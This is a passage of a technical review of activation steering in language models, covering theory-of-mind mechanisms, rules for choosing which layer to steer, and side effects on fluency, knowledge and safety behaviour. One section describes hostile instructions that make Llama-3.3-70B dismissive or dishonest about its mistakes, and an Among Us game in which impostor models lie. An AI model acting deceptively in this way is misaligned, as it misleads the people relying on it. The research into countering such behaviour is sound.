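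Changing what a model reports may not change what it does with the information. The companion paper gave Qwen2.5-3B a sorting rule in which blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. Directions trained to change the reported colour did so every time, but never changed who received the object. Directions trained on the recipient changed the recipient every time and the reported colour in 32% of cases. The separation was only partial in Falcon3-3B, where the colour directions also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. The task does not involve beliefs, but a similar split could explain how a model can name the firewood a camper wants and then offer water.

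Adding questions about outdated photographs to a false-belief test would show whether a vector's effect is specific to beliefs. Adding plain questions about the present would show whether the vector also distorts the model's account of reality.

### Evidence for parts specific to minds

The best-known evidence for specialised parts comes from Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*. They estimated how much each weight affected false-belief performance, excluded those also important for general language, and replaced the most sensitive of the rest with an average value. Changing at most 0.005% of the weights in any matrix lowered Llama-3-8B's average score on a set of theory-of-mind tasks from 62% to 49%, while changing random weights had no such effect. Petrova (2025), in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, presented this as the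 discovery of a specialised subset of parameters behind social reasoning.

The detailed scores don't fit that description. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If Sam only reads the label, the belief is false, and in a control version Sam learns what is really inside. These are the percentages correct before and after Wu and colleagues changed the weights:

| Model | False belief | Informed character |
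|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 → 32.0 | 94.5 → 81.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.5 → 96.0 | 89.5 → 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.5 → 54.5 | 77.0 → 40.0 |

Two of the three models got better at false beliefs. Qwen's gain of 36 points nearly matches its loss of 37 on the control, as one would expect if the model had begun to favour the label. Wu and colleagues tried up to 25 amounts of change for each model and reported the one that lowered theory-of-mind scores most, which exaggerates the typical effect.

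The changed models were also worse at copying text and, in most cases, at answering exam questions. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to rotary position encoding, which many models use to represent each word's position. Jamba, a model without this encoding, had no comparable set of weights, although it scored about as well as Llama-3-8B on the theory-of-mind tasks. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, told Stevens Institute of Technology that models use "built-in patterns for tracking positions and relationships" to make social inferences. His description is much closer to the general tracking in the lookback account than to a module specifically for reasoning about other minds.

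*On Emergent Social World Models* offers better evidence for a social mechanism. The researchers interpret their ablation results as showing that theory of mind and the understanding of implied meaning share mechanisms. However, their check on basic language ability doesn't rule out a mechanism that also handles photographs and code, because a model can write grammatically without keeping track of outdated records.

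The companion paper by Steele and colleagues found no mechanism specific to belief. They trained directions to select the value in a hypothetical situation ("if things were different"), and these directions also worked for beliefs, films and the past. In three models, the effect on these other cases was 71% to 89% of the way from a random control to full control. Beliefs were more similar to reported speech than to paintings or hypotheticals, so the shared mechanism has some internal structure. But all three models had about 3 billion parameters, and Steele and colleagues had found that models of this size are unreliable when belief and reality conflict.

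None of these studies rules out that models have parts that handle only beliefs. Sahin and colleagues tested three simple story templates, each with one change that a character misses. Their results don't show whether the same heads matter when a character receives several updates, some of them false, or when the question is about desires and intentions. Another team generated stories designed to be much harder, and GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell to 9%.

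Stories with several characters would be especially informative. If Alice and Bob have each missed a different move, a single switch between old and current information can't give the right answer for both, so the model must also track whose information is outdated. For beliefs about beliefs, Steele and colleagues found in a preliminary test that one model used the same value slot for a question about what Anna thinks Ben thinks as for an ordinary belief question. Another model had a separate selector for the question about Anna and Ben.

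## How the layer is chosen, and why studies disagree

CoSToM and STAR act on a model's first few layers, while the studies of attention heads and belief tracking point to the middle and later ones. Steering at a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering at all. Part of the disagreement comes from the rules researchers use to choose a layer, most of which don't measure the effect of steering.

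### What each rule measures

| Rule | What it measures | Cost for a 32-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Try every layer | How much steering changes the score | 32 steered runs per held-out example |
| Probe accuracy | How well a classifier can read the property | One ordinary run per example, plus 32 classifiers |
| Exact patching | Whether copying in a layer's activation changes the answer | 32 patched runs per pair of texts |
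| Attribution patching | An estimate of the same effect | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair |
| LayerNavigator | How far apart examples and counterexamples are, and how well their differences line up | No runs beyond those that produce the vector |
| TopoSteer | How much the differences vary from pair to pair | No runs beyond those that produce the vector |
| Eye-tracking | How closely activations follow human reading times | Reading data, then a search of about 11 layers |

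The most direct way to choose a layer is to try every one. This requires separate examples for choosing the layer and for the final score. The number of runs rises quickly with the number of layers steered at once. A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers, so testing them all on 200 prompts takes 992,000 runs.

The rules that need less compute depend on assumptions. Ranking layers by probe accuracy assumes that the best layer for reading a property is also the best layer for changing it. Patching shows that an activation affects the answer, but it inserts an activation from one particular text, and a fixed vector at the same layer may have a smaller effect.

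LayerNavigator, which Hao Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds two scores for each layer, discriminability and consistency. Discriminability is high when examples and counterexamples lie far apart along the steering direction compared with the variation within each group. Consistency is the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference between the example and counterexample in each pair. A cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

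### Eye movements and the middle third

The eye-tracking rule comes from *CogSteer*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues. They reduced each word's activation to a single number and correlated it with measures of how people's eyes moved over the same word, such as how long they looked at it. In GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, the correlation peaked in the middle third of the layers. They conclude that these layers integrate meaning and are therefore the best place to intervene.

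A match between a layer's activations and human reading times is weak evidence about steering. People look longer at long and rare words, so activations could match reading times without containing anything worth changing. The eye-tracking data also only narrow the search to the middle third of the layers. An ordinary search on validation data then picks the layer from that range, so it can't show whether an early layer would have done as well.

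Wang and colleagues then trained an adapter, a small added network, in the chosen layer and compared it with adapters in all layers. With Llama-2-7B, the single-layer adapter averaged 80.5 on a set of language-understanding tasks, while adapters in all layers averaged 78.7. With Mistral-7B, the averages were 83.2 and 77.3. The single layer did slightly worse with GPT-2 Large, averaging 75.8 against 77.1. One well-chosen layer can therefore be enough for fine-tuning, but these experiments didn't test fixed vectors or social reasoning.

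### A tree through the differences

The TopoSteer rule (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, *TOPOSTEER*, 2026) starts from the same pairs used to build a contrastive vector. The difference between a pair's two activations is its displacement, and the steering vector is the average displacement. To score a layer, the rule first rescales each number in the layer's activations so that numbers with a wide range don't dominate. With 700 pairs, each layer then has a cloud of 700 points, one per pair.

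The score is the length of the cloud's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight links that connects every point. Suppose four pairs have the displacements (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (4, 1):

- Linking (0, 0) to (1, 0) adds a length of 1.
- Linking (1, 0) to (1, 1) adds another 1.
- The nearest point to (4, 1) is (1, 1), so the last link adds 3.

The layer's score is 5, and its steering vector is the average, (1.5, 0.5). Adding 10 to the first number of every displacement would change the steering vector to (11.5, 0.5) but leave the score at 5. Doubling all the distances between points would double the score to 10. The tree therefore measures how much the pairs differ from one another, not the change they have in common. Separation between examples and counterexamples lowers the score, but only through the rescaling.

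TopoSteer steers the layers with the highest scores, meaning the longest trees. This is surprising, because one would expect a single vector to work best where every pair calls for the same change. LayerNavigator favours such layers. Nguyen and colleagues prove that tree length and discriminability can rank layers in opposite orders. If the averages stay fixed and the variation within each group grows by a factor s, then:

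discriminability = B / (B + s²·W)

B is the variation between the groups and W is the original variation within them. When B and W are equal, doubling s lowers discriminability from 0.5 to 0.2 and doubles the length of the tree. The two rules provably differ, but we need experiments to find out which one picks better layers.

The format of the questions can also affect the tree. Nguyen and colleagues used yes/no questions in which the answer that fits the trait is "Yes" half the time and "No" the other half. The difference between the two words cancels in the average, but it splits the cloud into two groups joined by a long link. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also report the longest link's share of the total, which is 3/5 in the example above. When this share is high, one gap accounts for much of the score.

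### How well the tree predicts good layers

Nguyen and colleagues tested the rule on six traits, such as conscientiousness, in five models. They used 100 held-out questions per trait and measured the probability of the answer that fits the trait. These are the average percentages when they steered one layer. The last column is for a second version of TopoSteer, which shrinks or stretches every displacement to length 1 before building the tree:

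| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | Discriminability only | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

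In Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B, no rule raised the score by as much as one point. In Qwen-3B, choosing by discriminability alone lowered it by three points, and using that rule to choose three layers lowered it by eight, to 56.4%. The effect of steering on conscientiousness also varied by layer in Llama-8B. Early layers had little effect, layer 15 improved the score, and some other layers lowered it below the unsteered model's.

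Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in ten of fifteen comparisons and tied in one, across tests with one, two and three steered layers. That count matches the results of the unit-length version, but the standard version won seven, tied one and lost seven. With two or three layers, the standard version also left Qwen-3B about three points worse than no steering, while the unit-length version raised that model's score to 77.6% and 79.7%.

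These results undermine part of the argument for TopoSteer. Nguyen and colleagues criticise LayerNavigator's consistency score for ignoring the length of the displacements, but the better-performing version of TopoSteer ignores it too. Its tree is long when the displacements point in different directions, so it favours layers with roughly the opposite of consistency. The paper doesn't explain why a fixed vector should work well in layers where the directions vary.

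The largest difference was for conscientiousness in Qwen-3B. LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and scored 51.6%, while the unit-length version chose layers 33 to 35, the last three in the model, and scored 84.9%. With so little computation left, the vector can interact little with the content of the question. Some of the gain may come from correcting a general preference for "Yes" or "No", as in the barista stories.

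### Different layers for each prompt

The best layer may also depend on the prompt. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, tested this on six traits from the same set of yes/no questions, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another 8-billion-parameter model, Aya. Their method works as follows:

1. For each of 200 training prompts, they steer the 32 layers one at a time and record how much each raises the probability of the answer that fits the trait.
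2. They train a small network to predict this ranking from the text of the prompt.
3. For a new prompt, the network ranks the layers without any trial runs, and the model adds the vectors at the top few.

The table gives the average gain in percentage points with three steered layers. It leaves out prompts on which the unsteered model was already at least 99% sure of the right answer:

| How the three layers were chosen | Llama | Aya |
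|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, one set for all prompts | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Best fixed set on the training prompts | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Predicted ranking for each prompt | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Two fixed sets, one for each predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Best set for each prompt, found using the right answers | 32.5 | 21.7 |

Choosing layers for each prompt gained about five points over the best fixed set on Llama and nothing on Aya. As a control (fourth row), Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a classifier to predict whether "Yes" or "No" fits the trait, then used one fixed set of layers for "Yes" and another for "No". This did as well as the full ranking on Llama and much better on Aya, so most of the benefit comes from predicting which answer to push towards.

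The classifier picked the right answer in 96.6% of test cases, so on this benchmark it could almost replace the steered model. An open-ended negotiation has no "Yes" or "No" to predict, so the gain might not carry over.

The control had an advantage because finding its two sets took 155 times as many runs as training the ranker. With the same number of runs, the control still won all twelve comparisons on Aya but lost eight of twelve on Llama. In another test, Nelwan and Wicaksono gave each prompt the best layers for a different prompt with the same right answer. The prompt's own best layers worked better in all twelve settings. The best layers therefore depend on more than the right answer, although finding them required knowing that answer.

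Nguyen and colleagues also ran the per-prompt ranker on their five models. It averaged 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for standard TopoSteer, but took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4. The unit-length version of TopoSteer averaged 81.5%, so switching versions helped about as much as training a ranker. A user would need held-out steering runs to choose between the versions, and the method was meant to avoid those runs.

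Adjusting steering to the input can matter more for some models than for others. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, located the layers involved in judging whether an argument is logically valid and whether it is plausible. They then steered models to judge validity regardless of plausibility. Some models didn't respond to fixed steering settings, but choosing the settings for each input raised their accuracy by up to 15 points.

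### Fixed vectors favour the middle

Fixed vectors seem to work best in the middle layers on yes/no questions. Nelwan and Wicaksono found that the effective layers of both Llama and Aya formed a band in the middle. Steering a third layer from this band added 8.0 points on Llama and 7.3 on Aya, while steering a third layer near the input added 0.02 and 0.15.

The vectors within the band had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 on Llama and 0.61 on Aya, so these layers could partly substitute for one another. Studies that pick different middle layers may therefore disagree less than their layer numbers suggest.

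The early layers may have failed because of how the vectors were made. At the answer token, an early activation probably contains little besides the word "Yes" or "No", which cancels out when the two are equally common. The vector would then be close to zero. STAR's examples and counterexamples used different words throughout, so even layer 2 would give a substantial vector, though it would mostly represent wording. That may be enough to make a buyer sound polite.

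### Rereading the dialogue

CoSToM's evidence for the early layers came from a second copy of the model, which answered questions using the first copy's activations. With activations from Llama's layer 0, it identified the first camper's desires almost as well as a model that read the text. A single layer is unlikely to be enough to infer what the camper wants, so the second copy was probably recovering the words from the activations and doing the reasoning itself.

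Pan and colleagues anticipated this problem when they trained the LatentQA decoder, warning that a decoder could "cheat" by reading the original words out of the activations. In some of the training data, they therefore hid the activations for an instruction, such as "talk like a pirate", and kept only those for the text after it. The decoder then had to detect the instruction from its effect on the later activations. By contrast, CoSToM's test gives the decoder the activations for the dialogue itself, including any line in which a camper asks for firewood.

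Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues showed that a decoder can answer questions correctly just by recovering the input text from a model's activations. They trained a model to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations at layers 1 to 15, then gave the rebuilt text and a factual question to an ordinary copy of Llama. It answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, the same as a decoder trained to read the activations directly. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the activations contain an inference about a person, though they may also contain such inferences.

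### Unreadable late activations

Rereading explains the high scores in the early layers, but not why Llama's scores collapse in the later ones. That may be due to where the decoder receives the activations. The code that Li and colleagues released for CoSToM has separate settings for the layer it reads from and the layer it writes to, but the instructions don't give a value for the write layer. CoSToM builds on LatentQA, which writes to layer 0.

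If CoSToM does the same, its decoder receives heavily processed activations from layer 24 where it normally receives something close to the original words. This mismatch would grow with depth and would lower the scores even if no information had been lost. Pan and colleagues accepted a mismatch between layers 15 and 0 because they trained their decoder to handle it. CoSToM's layer-by-layer test used an untrained decoder, and Barez and colleagues describe unfamiliar activations as an inherent problem for such methods.

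Two decoders can get very different results from the same layer. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues inserted activations from Llama's layer 15 at the first layer of a copy that hadn't been trained to read them, the copy answered about 12% of the factual questions correctly. A trained decoder reading the same layer answered 61%. The trained decoder also received activations for every token, while the untrained copy received them for only one, so training may not account for the whole gap. Still, the low score clearly doesn't mean that layer 15 contained no relevant information.

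Even the wording of the decoder's prompt can make information seem absent. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a document's averaged activations into Qwen3-4B. When they asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When they instead had it continue a text that began "The following is a scientific abstract", it produced some information about the topic. Even with the best settings they found, 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, notes in its guide to a similar method that finding a good place to insert an activation requires human judgement.

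### CoSToM's linear probes

Li and colleagues partly answer these objections. They also trained linear probes on CoSToM's activations to predict the campers' mental states, and found the most usable information in the early layers. Each probe is trained on the layer it reads and doesn't pass the activation to a second model, so a mismatch with the decoder can't explain this result.

They measured V-usable information, which is how much better a given kind of classifier predicts the answer when it has the activation as input. Suppose three answers are equally likely. Without the activation, the best a classifier can do is give the right answer a probability of 1/3, for a log loss of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If adding the activation raises this probability to 2/3, the loss falls to 0.58 bits, so the activation provides 1 bit of usable information.

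The probe results are consistent with the early layers mainly encoding which words appear in the text. A camper who wants firewood probably mentions it often, so a classifier could predict the desire from word counts alone. Training the same probe on word counts would show how much accuracy the activations add. Li and colleagues don't report this control, or which tokens' activations they used.

The measure may also underestimate the information in the later layers, if probes overfit more there. The negotiation data have only 1,335 training examples, while each Llama activation has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe can therefore fit the examples almost perfectly and then make confident mistakes on new dialogues, which greatly reduces the measured information.

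The barista stories test inference better, and in them Noor's view emerged only in the middle layers. The campsite dialogues may follow the same pattern, with the evidence for what a camper wants present from the earliest layers and the inference appearing in later ones.

### Reading a layer and changing it

Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from which tokens researchers examined. The head-level studies and much of the mechanistic work looked at the last token of the prompt. In the earliest layers, this token's activation contains little information about the story because attention has not yet moved much of it there. CoSToM's decoder received activations from the dialogue, where even the earliest layers contain the relevant words. Early layers can therefore be informative at the dialogue tokens, even though later layers matter more at the last token of the prompt.

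The best layer also depends on the kind of change. CoSToM's trained changes depend on the dialogue and pass through all the later layers, so they could improve inferences that form many layers after the change. A fixed vector can't adapt to the dialogue, so it probably has to act at a layer where the model already represents something close to the inference.

How a model is scored can also change which layers seem important. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from models and measured the damage. Only the first few layers seemed critical when the researchers compared the probabilities of given answers. But when the models had to write their answers, the middle and deeper layers proved essential for reasoning and for keeping longer text coherent. A layer chosen with single-word completions, as in STAR, may therefore be a poor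 choice for steering a conversation.

To compare the early and middle layers fairly, researchers would have to steer each layer in turn while the model negotiates, use one set of dialogues to choose the best layer, and use another set to score the model's offers when that layer is steered. Neither CoSToM nor STAR reports such a test.

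## Side effects on fluency, knowledge and other behaviour

Even at the best layer, a steering vector affects all the computation that follows, so it can change much more than the intended behaviour. A model steered to be kinder may also give longer answers, repeat itself or do worse on factual questions. The studies of social reasoning mostly checked for such changes briefly or not at all. Broader measurements from 2026 suggest that steering normally has side effects, even when the text stays fluent.

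### Measuring effect and damage together

Stronger steering usually produces both more of the target behaviour and more damage. A method tested at a single strength can therefore look harmless just because its effect is weak. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by varying the strength of each adjustable method and plotting the damage against the effect. Its test suite, SteerScope, compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each method is used to bring a given concept into the model's replies to ordinary instructions. Most methods were tested on 500 concepts, with 72 pairs of example replies for each concept.

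One of SteerScope's 15 metrics measures the intended effect of steering, with GPT-4o-mini scoring how clearly each reply expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure damage, covering fluency, relevance to the instruction, exam knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, exact instruction-following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The other three measure how well the effect holds in other languages and how much it depends on the number and choice of training examples.

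To combine the eleven damage scores, the researchers divide each loss by the length of its scale and take the average:

composite side effect = average of (loss compared with the unsteered model / length of the scale)

The composite can be small even when there is a serious loss in one ability. Suppose fluency falls from 2.0 to 1.6 on its two-point scale, which is a loss of 0.2 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and exam accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, a loss of 0.1. If the other nine scores stay the same, the composite is 0.3 / 11, or about 0.03.

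### Prompting is hard to beat

On both models, any activation steering method that made the model express the concepts more strongly than prompting did also had larger composite side effects. The main prompting method put a short instruction, written by a language model for each concept, before the user's request. A-PSR, one of the strongest steering methods, learns a direction at every layer and adjusts the strength for each token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

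This finding doesn't depend on giving the eleven measures equal weight. Yang and colleagues recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights, and in at least 99.8% of them nothing beat prompting on both effect and damage. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, this was still true in 89% of sets for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

The table shows results for some of the methods on the 9-billion-parameter model, using 50 concepts that suit ordinary text. Each cell gives the change in English, then the average change in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All the scales run from 0 to 2:

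| Method | Concept score gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| One fixed prompt template | 1.45 / 1.46 | 0.51 / 0.70 | −0.03 / −0.12 |
| A-PSR (learned, every layer) | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| HyperSteer (a network generates the vector) | 1.25 / 1.32 | 0.44 / 0.82 | 0.09 / 0.20 |
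| ReFT-r1 (learned, one layer) | 1.24 / 1.24 | 0.91 / 1.27 | 0.22 / 0.32 |
| LoRA | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.51 | 0.11 / 0.15 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 |
| Contrastive vector from shuffled labels | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.02 |

The contrastive vector, the usual choice in studies of social reasoning, had less than half the effect of the tailored prompt and reduced relevance about ten times as much. Methods that learn the intervention generally did better. Yang and colleagues suggest that training helps by giving these methods feedback on the task, whereas a difference of averages doesn't constrain what the model goes on to write. But ReFT-r1, which is also trained, reduced relevance more than any other method in the table. A-PSR also needed more examples to approach its full effect, while the contrastive vector achieved a large share of its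 smaller effect with just a few.

Some of the lost relevance comes from the task itself, because the fixed template requires the model to include the concept even if it has nothing to do with the question. Making a reply more empathetic doesn't require an unrelated subject, so SteerScope may overstate this loss for social steering.

SteerScope takes its concepts from a list of features found inside Gemma models. These concepts aren't social skills, and getting one into a reply is very different from working out what someone believes. Every single-layer method in the suite steers at layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% of the way through the larger one, so a better layer might have improved some results. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose each method's strength on the same prompts they used for evaluation, which may overstate how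 well the adjustable methods work.

### More damage in other languages

Steering usually brought out the concept about as well in other languages as in English, but it reduced relevance more and often fluency too. Of the 15 methods that had a sizeable overall effect in English on the larger model, 14 lost more relevance in the other languages and ten lost more fluency. HyperSteer's concept score, for example, was slightly higher in the other languages than in English, but its loss of relevance was nearly twice as large.

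Yang and colleagues summarise this with a retention score, the share of the overall improvement in English that remains in the other languages. The overall score combines concept expression, relevance and fluency, and is zero if a reply scores zero on any of them. On the smaller and larger models respectively, retention was 100% and 95% for the tailored prompt, 92% and 96% for A-PSR, and 46% and 88% for the contrastive vector. Scoring only concept expression would have missed most of these losses.

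### Steering one behaviour and measuring 67

Some side effects are changes in style that may or may not be welcome. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured many of these in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a contrastive vector for each of 67 behaviours, and 47 to 52 of the vectors in each model reliably changed the intended behaviour. They then steered with each of these vectors in turn and scored the replies for all 67 behaviours.

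The researchers tested each vector on 96 prompts, with four replies at each of five strengths. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored most behaviours from 1 to 4. For each pair of steered and measured behaviours, the researchers fitted a line to the scores and recorded how far the score moved between the lowest and highest strengths. These changes form a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

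The side-effect experiments used only steering strengths that kept replies fluent, with perplexity no more than 20% above normal. The strength chosen in STAR for emotional replies tripled perplexity, so it would probably have failed this test. Even within this limit, between a third and a half of the pairs showed a significant side effect. A typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions in a smaller control experiment.

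One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Vectors that make a model take more initiative also tend to make it explain more, give more examples and answer less concisely. Other vectors do the reverse. Reply length alone explains at most 19% of the variation, so the pattern also involves what the model writes. Removing the pattern leaves about half of the significant side effects largely unchanged.

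Steering can also shift safety behaviour, such as how readily a model refuses harmful requests.

### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

A common way to predict side effects is to compare steering vectors. If the vectors for two behaviours have a high cosine similarity, steering towards one should also increase the other. But side effects often depend on which of the two behaviours is steered, and cosine similarity can't capture this because it is symmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

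Ong and colleagues used cosine similarity to predict side effects for held-out behaviours, and it explained at most 19% of the variation. The best of several adjusted versions explained 23%, but this figure is optimistic because the best version differed between models and they could identify it only after measuring the side effects.

The asymmetry makes more sense once we separate the direction that produces a behaviour from the direction that detects it. Suppose the thoroughness vector is (1, 0) and its probe has weights (1, −2), while the uncertainty vector is (0.6, 0.8) and its probe has weights (1, 1). If the layers in between leave the vectors unchanged:

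- Steering towards thoroughness changes the uncertainty reading by 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = +1.
- Steering towards uncertainty changes the thoroughness reading by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.

The cosine similarity is 0.6 both ways, so it would wrongly predict two increases.

### Forecasting a side effect

Ong and colleagues' forecasts use this distinction, and also estimate how the vector changes on its way through the model:

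forecast effect of steering i on behaviour j = (W·v_i) · r_j

Here v_i is the steering vector and r_j contains the probe weights for the other behaviour. W is a matrix that predicts the activation four or five layers later from the activation at the steered layer. The researchers trained W and the probes on 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model, so the forecasts need no steered text. The full matrix needed about 128,000 steered replies.

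Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. But cosine similarity scored 66 to 75% on its own top tenth, and the differences between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

The forecasts ranked side effects better than cosine similarity did. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity, where 1 would be a perfect match. Knowing which behaviours any vector easily changes was more helpful for predicting the size of an effect. The forecasts could help a researcher decide what to test first, but they aren't accurate enough to replace the tests.

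### Empathy and customer support

The 67 behaviours include empathy, de-escalation, adapting to an audience and keeping a consistent tone. Some prompts come from upset users, such as a customer whose app has crashed for the third time and lost their work.

A vector for "resolution orientation", which means giving a customer concrete steps towards a solution instead of only sympathising, had one of the largest side effects. It raised Gemma-3-4B's score for giving examples by 1.04 points. The largest, 1.09 points, came from steering the model to explain its policies clearly when it declines a request, which also made it volunteer more suggestions. Both fit the general pattern of the model saying more. An empathy vector might have a similar effect, since acknowledging someone's feelings often means elaborating, so a study of empathy should check whether replies also contain more unrequested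 advice.

The judge model's scores for empathy may be more reliable than most. A human rater scored samples for 15 behaviours, and the judge model's rankings matched the rater's closely enough to meet the researchers' target on only four. Empathy was one of the four, with a correlation of 0.99. The evidence is limited because the rater was one of the researchers and started from ratings drafted by a language model.

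The list doesn't include bargaining, sharing money or tracking false beliefs. It is still unknown, for example, whether a vector that improves answers about Noor's beliefs also makes a model more hesitant or more talkative.

### Compassion and honesty in a 70-billion-parameter model

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, worked with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used hostile instructions to make it dismissive towards people in distress, or dishonest about its own mistakes, and then tried to undo this by steering. They compared three methods:

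- Fixed steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Target steering clamps an activation to a chosen value along the steering direction, but only if it starts below a threshold.
- Mirror steering uses the same threshold but moves each activation in proportion to how far below the threshold it is.

A judge model scored compassion, honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. Without steering, the model scored 82.2% on the MMLU exam questions:

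| Condition | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU (%) | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions, unsteered | 25 | 88 | – | 24 | 94 | – |
| Fixed steering | 78 | 87 | about 75 | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
| Target steering | 75 | 91 | 78.3 | 77 | 87 | 65.8 |
| Mirror steering | 71 | 95 | 82.1 | 62 | 89 | 78.9 |
| Good instructions, unsteered | 81 | 94 | – | 93 | 95 | – |

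Compassion steering with the target and mirror methods largely preserved the model's knowledge. Honesty steering with the target method lowered its knowledge score by 16 points, because many activations for neutral text, such as exam questions, lie below the honesty threshold in this model. The method therefore "corrected" activations for text that wasn't dishonest. Qwen3.6-27B didn't have this problem.

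A small example shows why mirror steering did less harm. Suppose the threshold is 0, target steering moves a token to 5, and mirror steering has a strength of 4, so it moves a token by 2 × 4 times its distance from the threshold. A neutral token at −0.1 moves by 5.1 with target steering but only 0.8 with mirror steering. A clearly dishonest token at −1 moves by 6 with target steering and 8 with mirror steering. Target steering therefore moves the neutral token almost as far as the dishonest one. But mirror steering also restored less honesty, so it may have done less harm partly because its effect was weaker.

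Side effects can look like the intended effect. Herbster and colleagues also tested honesty steering in a game based on Among Us, in which two impostors lie to the other players. Steering the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The researchers attribute this to honesty, arguing that steering had not measurably harmed the model's abilities. That is hard to accept for the target method, because it had lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points and an impostor that reasons badly would also lose more often. The mirror result is better evidence because that method lowered the score by only about three points.

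Fixed steering also made replies more repetitive as conversations went on, which a test of single replies would not have shown. Over ten turns of emotional support, the share of repeated four-word sequences within each reply rose from about 4% to 18% with fixed steering, but stayed stable with mirror steering.

### Steering every token or just one

Adding a vector at every position changes how the model represents the question and everything it has written so far. The vector is added again with each new token, so small risks can add up quickly. If steering gave each token a 1% chance of derailing the reply, about 63% of 100-token replies would go wrong. Steering only the last token of the prompt leaves earlier activations unchanged and affects later tokens only indirectly.

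In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this difference with vectors that make a model rely on a supplied document over what it learned in training. They tested SPARE, an existing method that steers many sparse-autoencoder features at once. Llama-3-8B scored about 64% on MMLU both without steering and when SPARE steered only the last token of the prompt. When SPARE steered every token, the score fell to 24%, about the level of random guessing, and the model produced fragments of web addresses.

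They apparently used the same strength in both cases, so steering every token changed the activations much more in total. A weaker vector might have avoided the collapse. Their method, which steers only 10 to 15 selected features in this model, still scored about 63% when applied to every token.

Steering a single token can also reduce accuracy. Applying SPARE to the last prompt token lowered Llama-3-8B's score on school mathematics problems from 38% to about 32–33% and Gemma-2-9B's from 63% to 53–55%, but barely changed their MMLU scores. The mathematics problems require several written steps, so an early disturbance has more chances to cause a mistake.

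Steering fewer tokens can also weaken the intended effect. When Herbster and colleagues limited fixed steering to the reply, coherence in the compassion test improved from 87 to 93, but compassion fell from 78 to 62. Honesty fell from 75 to 38. They suggest that steering the prompt as well weakens the hostile instructions before the model starts to reply.

### Adjusting the strength to the input

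Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), the method that steers strongly only when it detects unwanted behaviour, multiplies the usual strength by a factor g:

h' = h + g(h)·alpha·v
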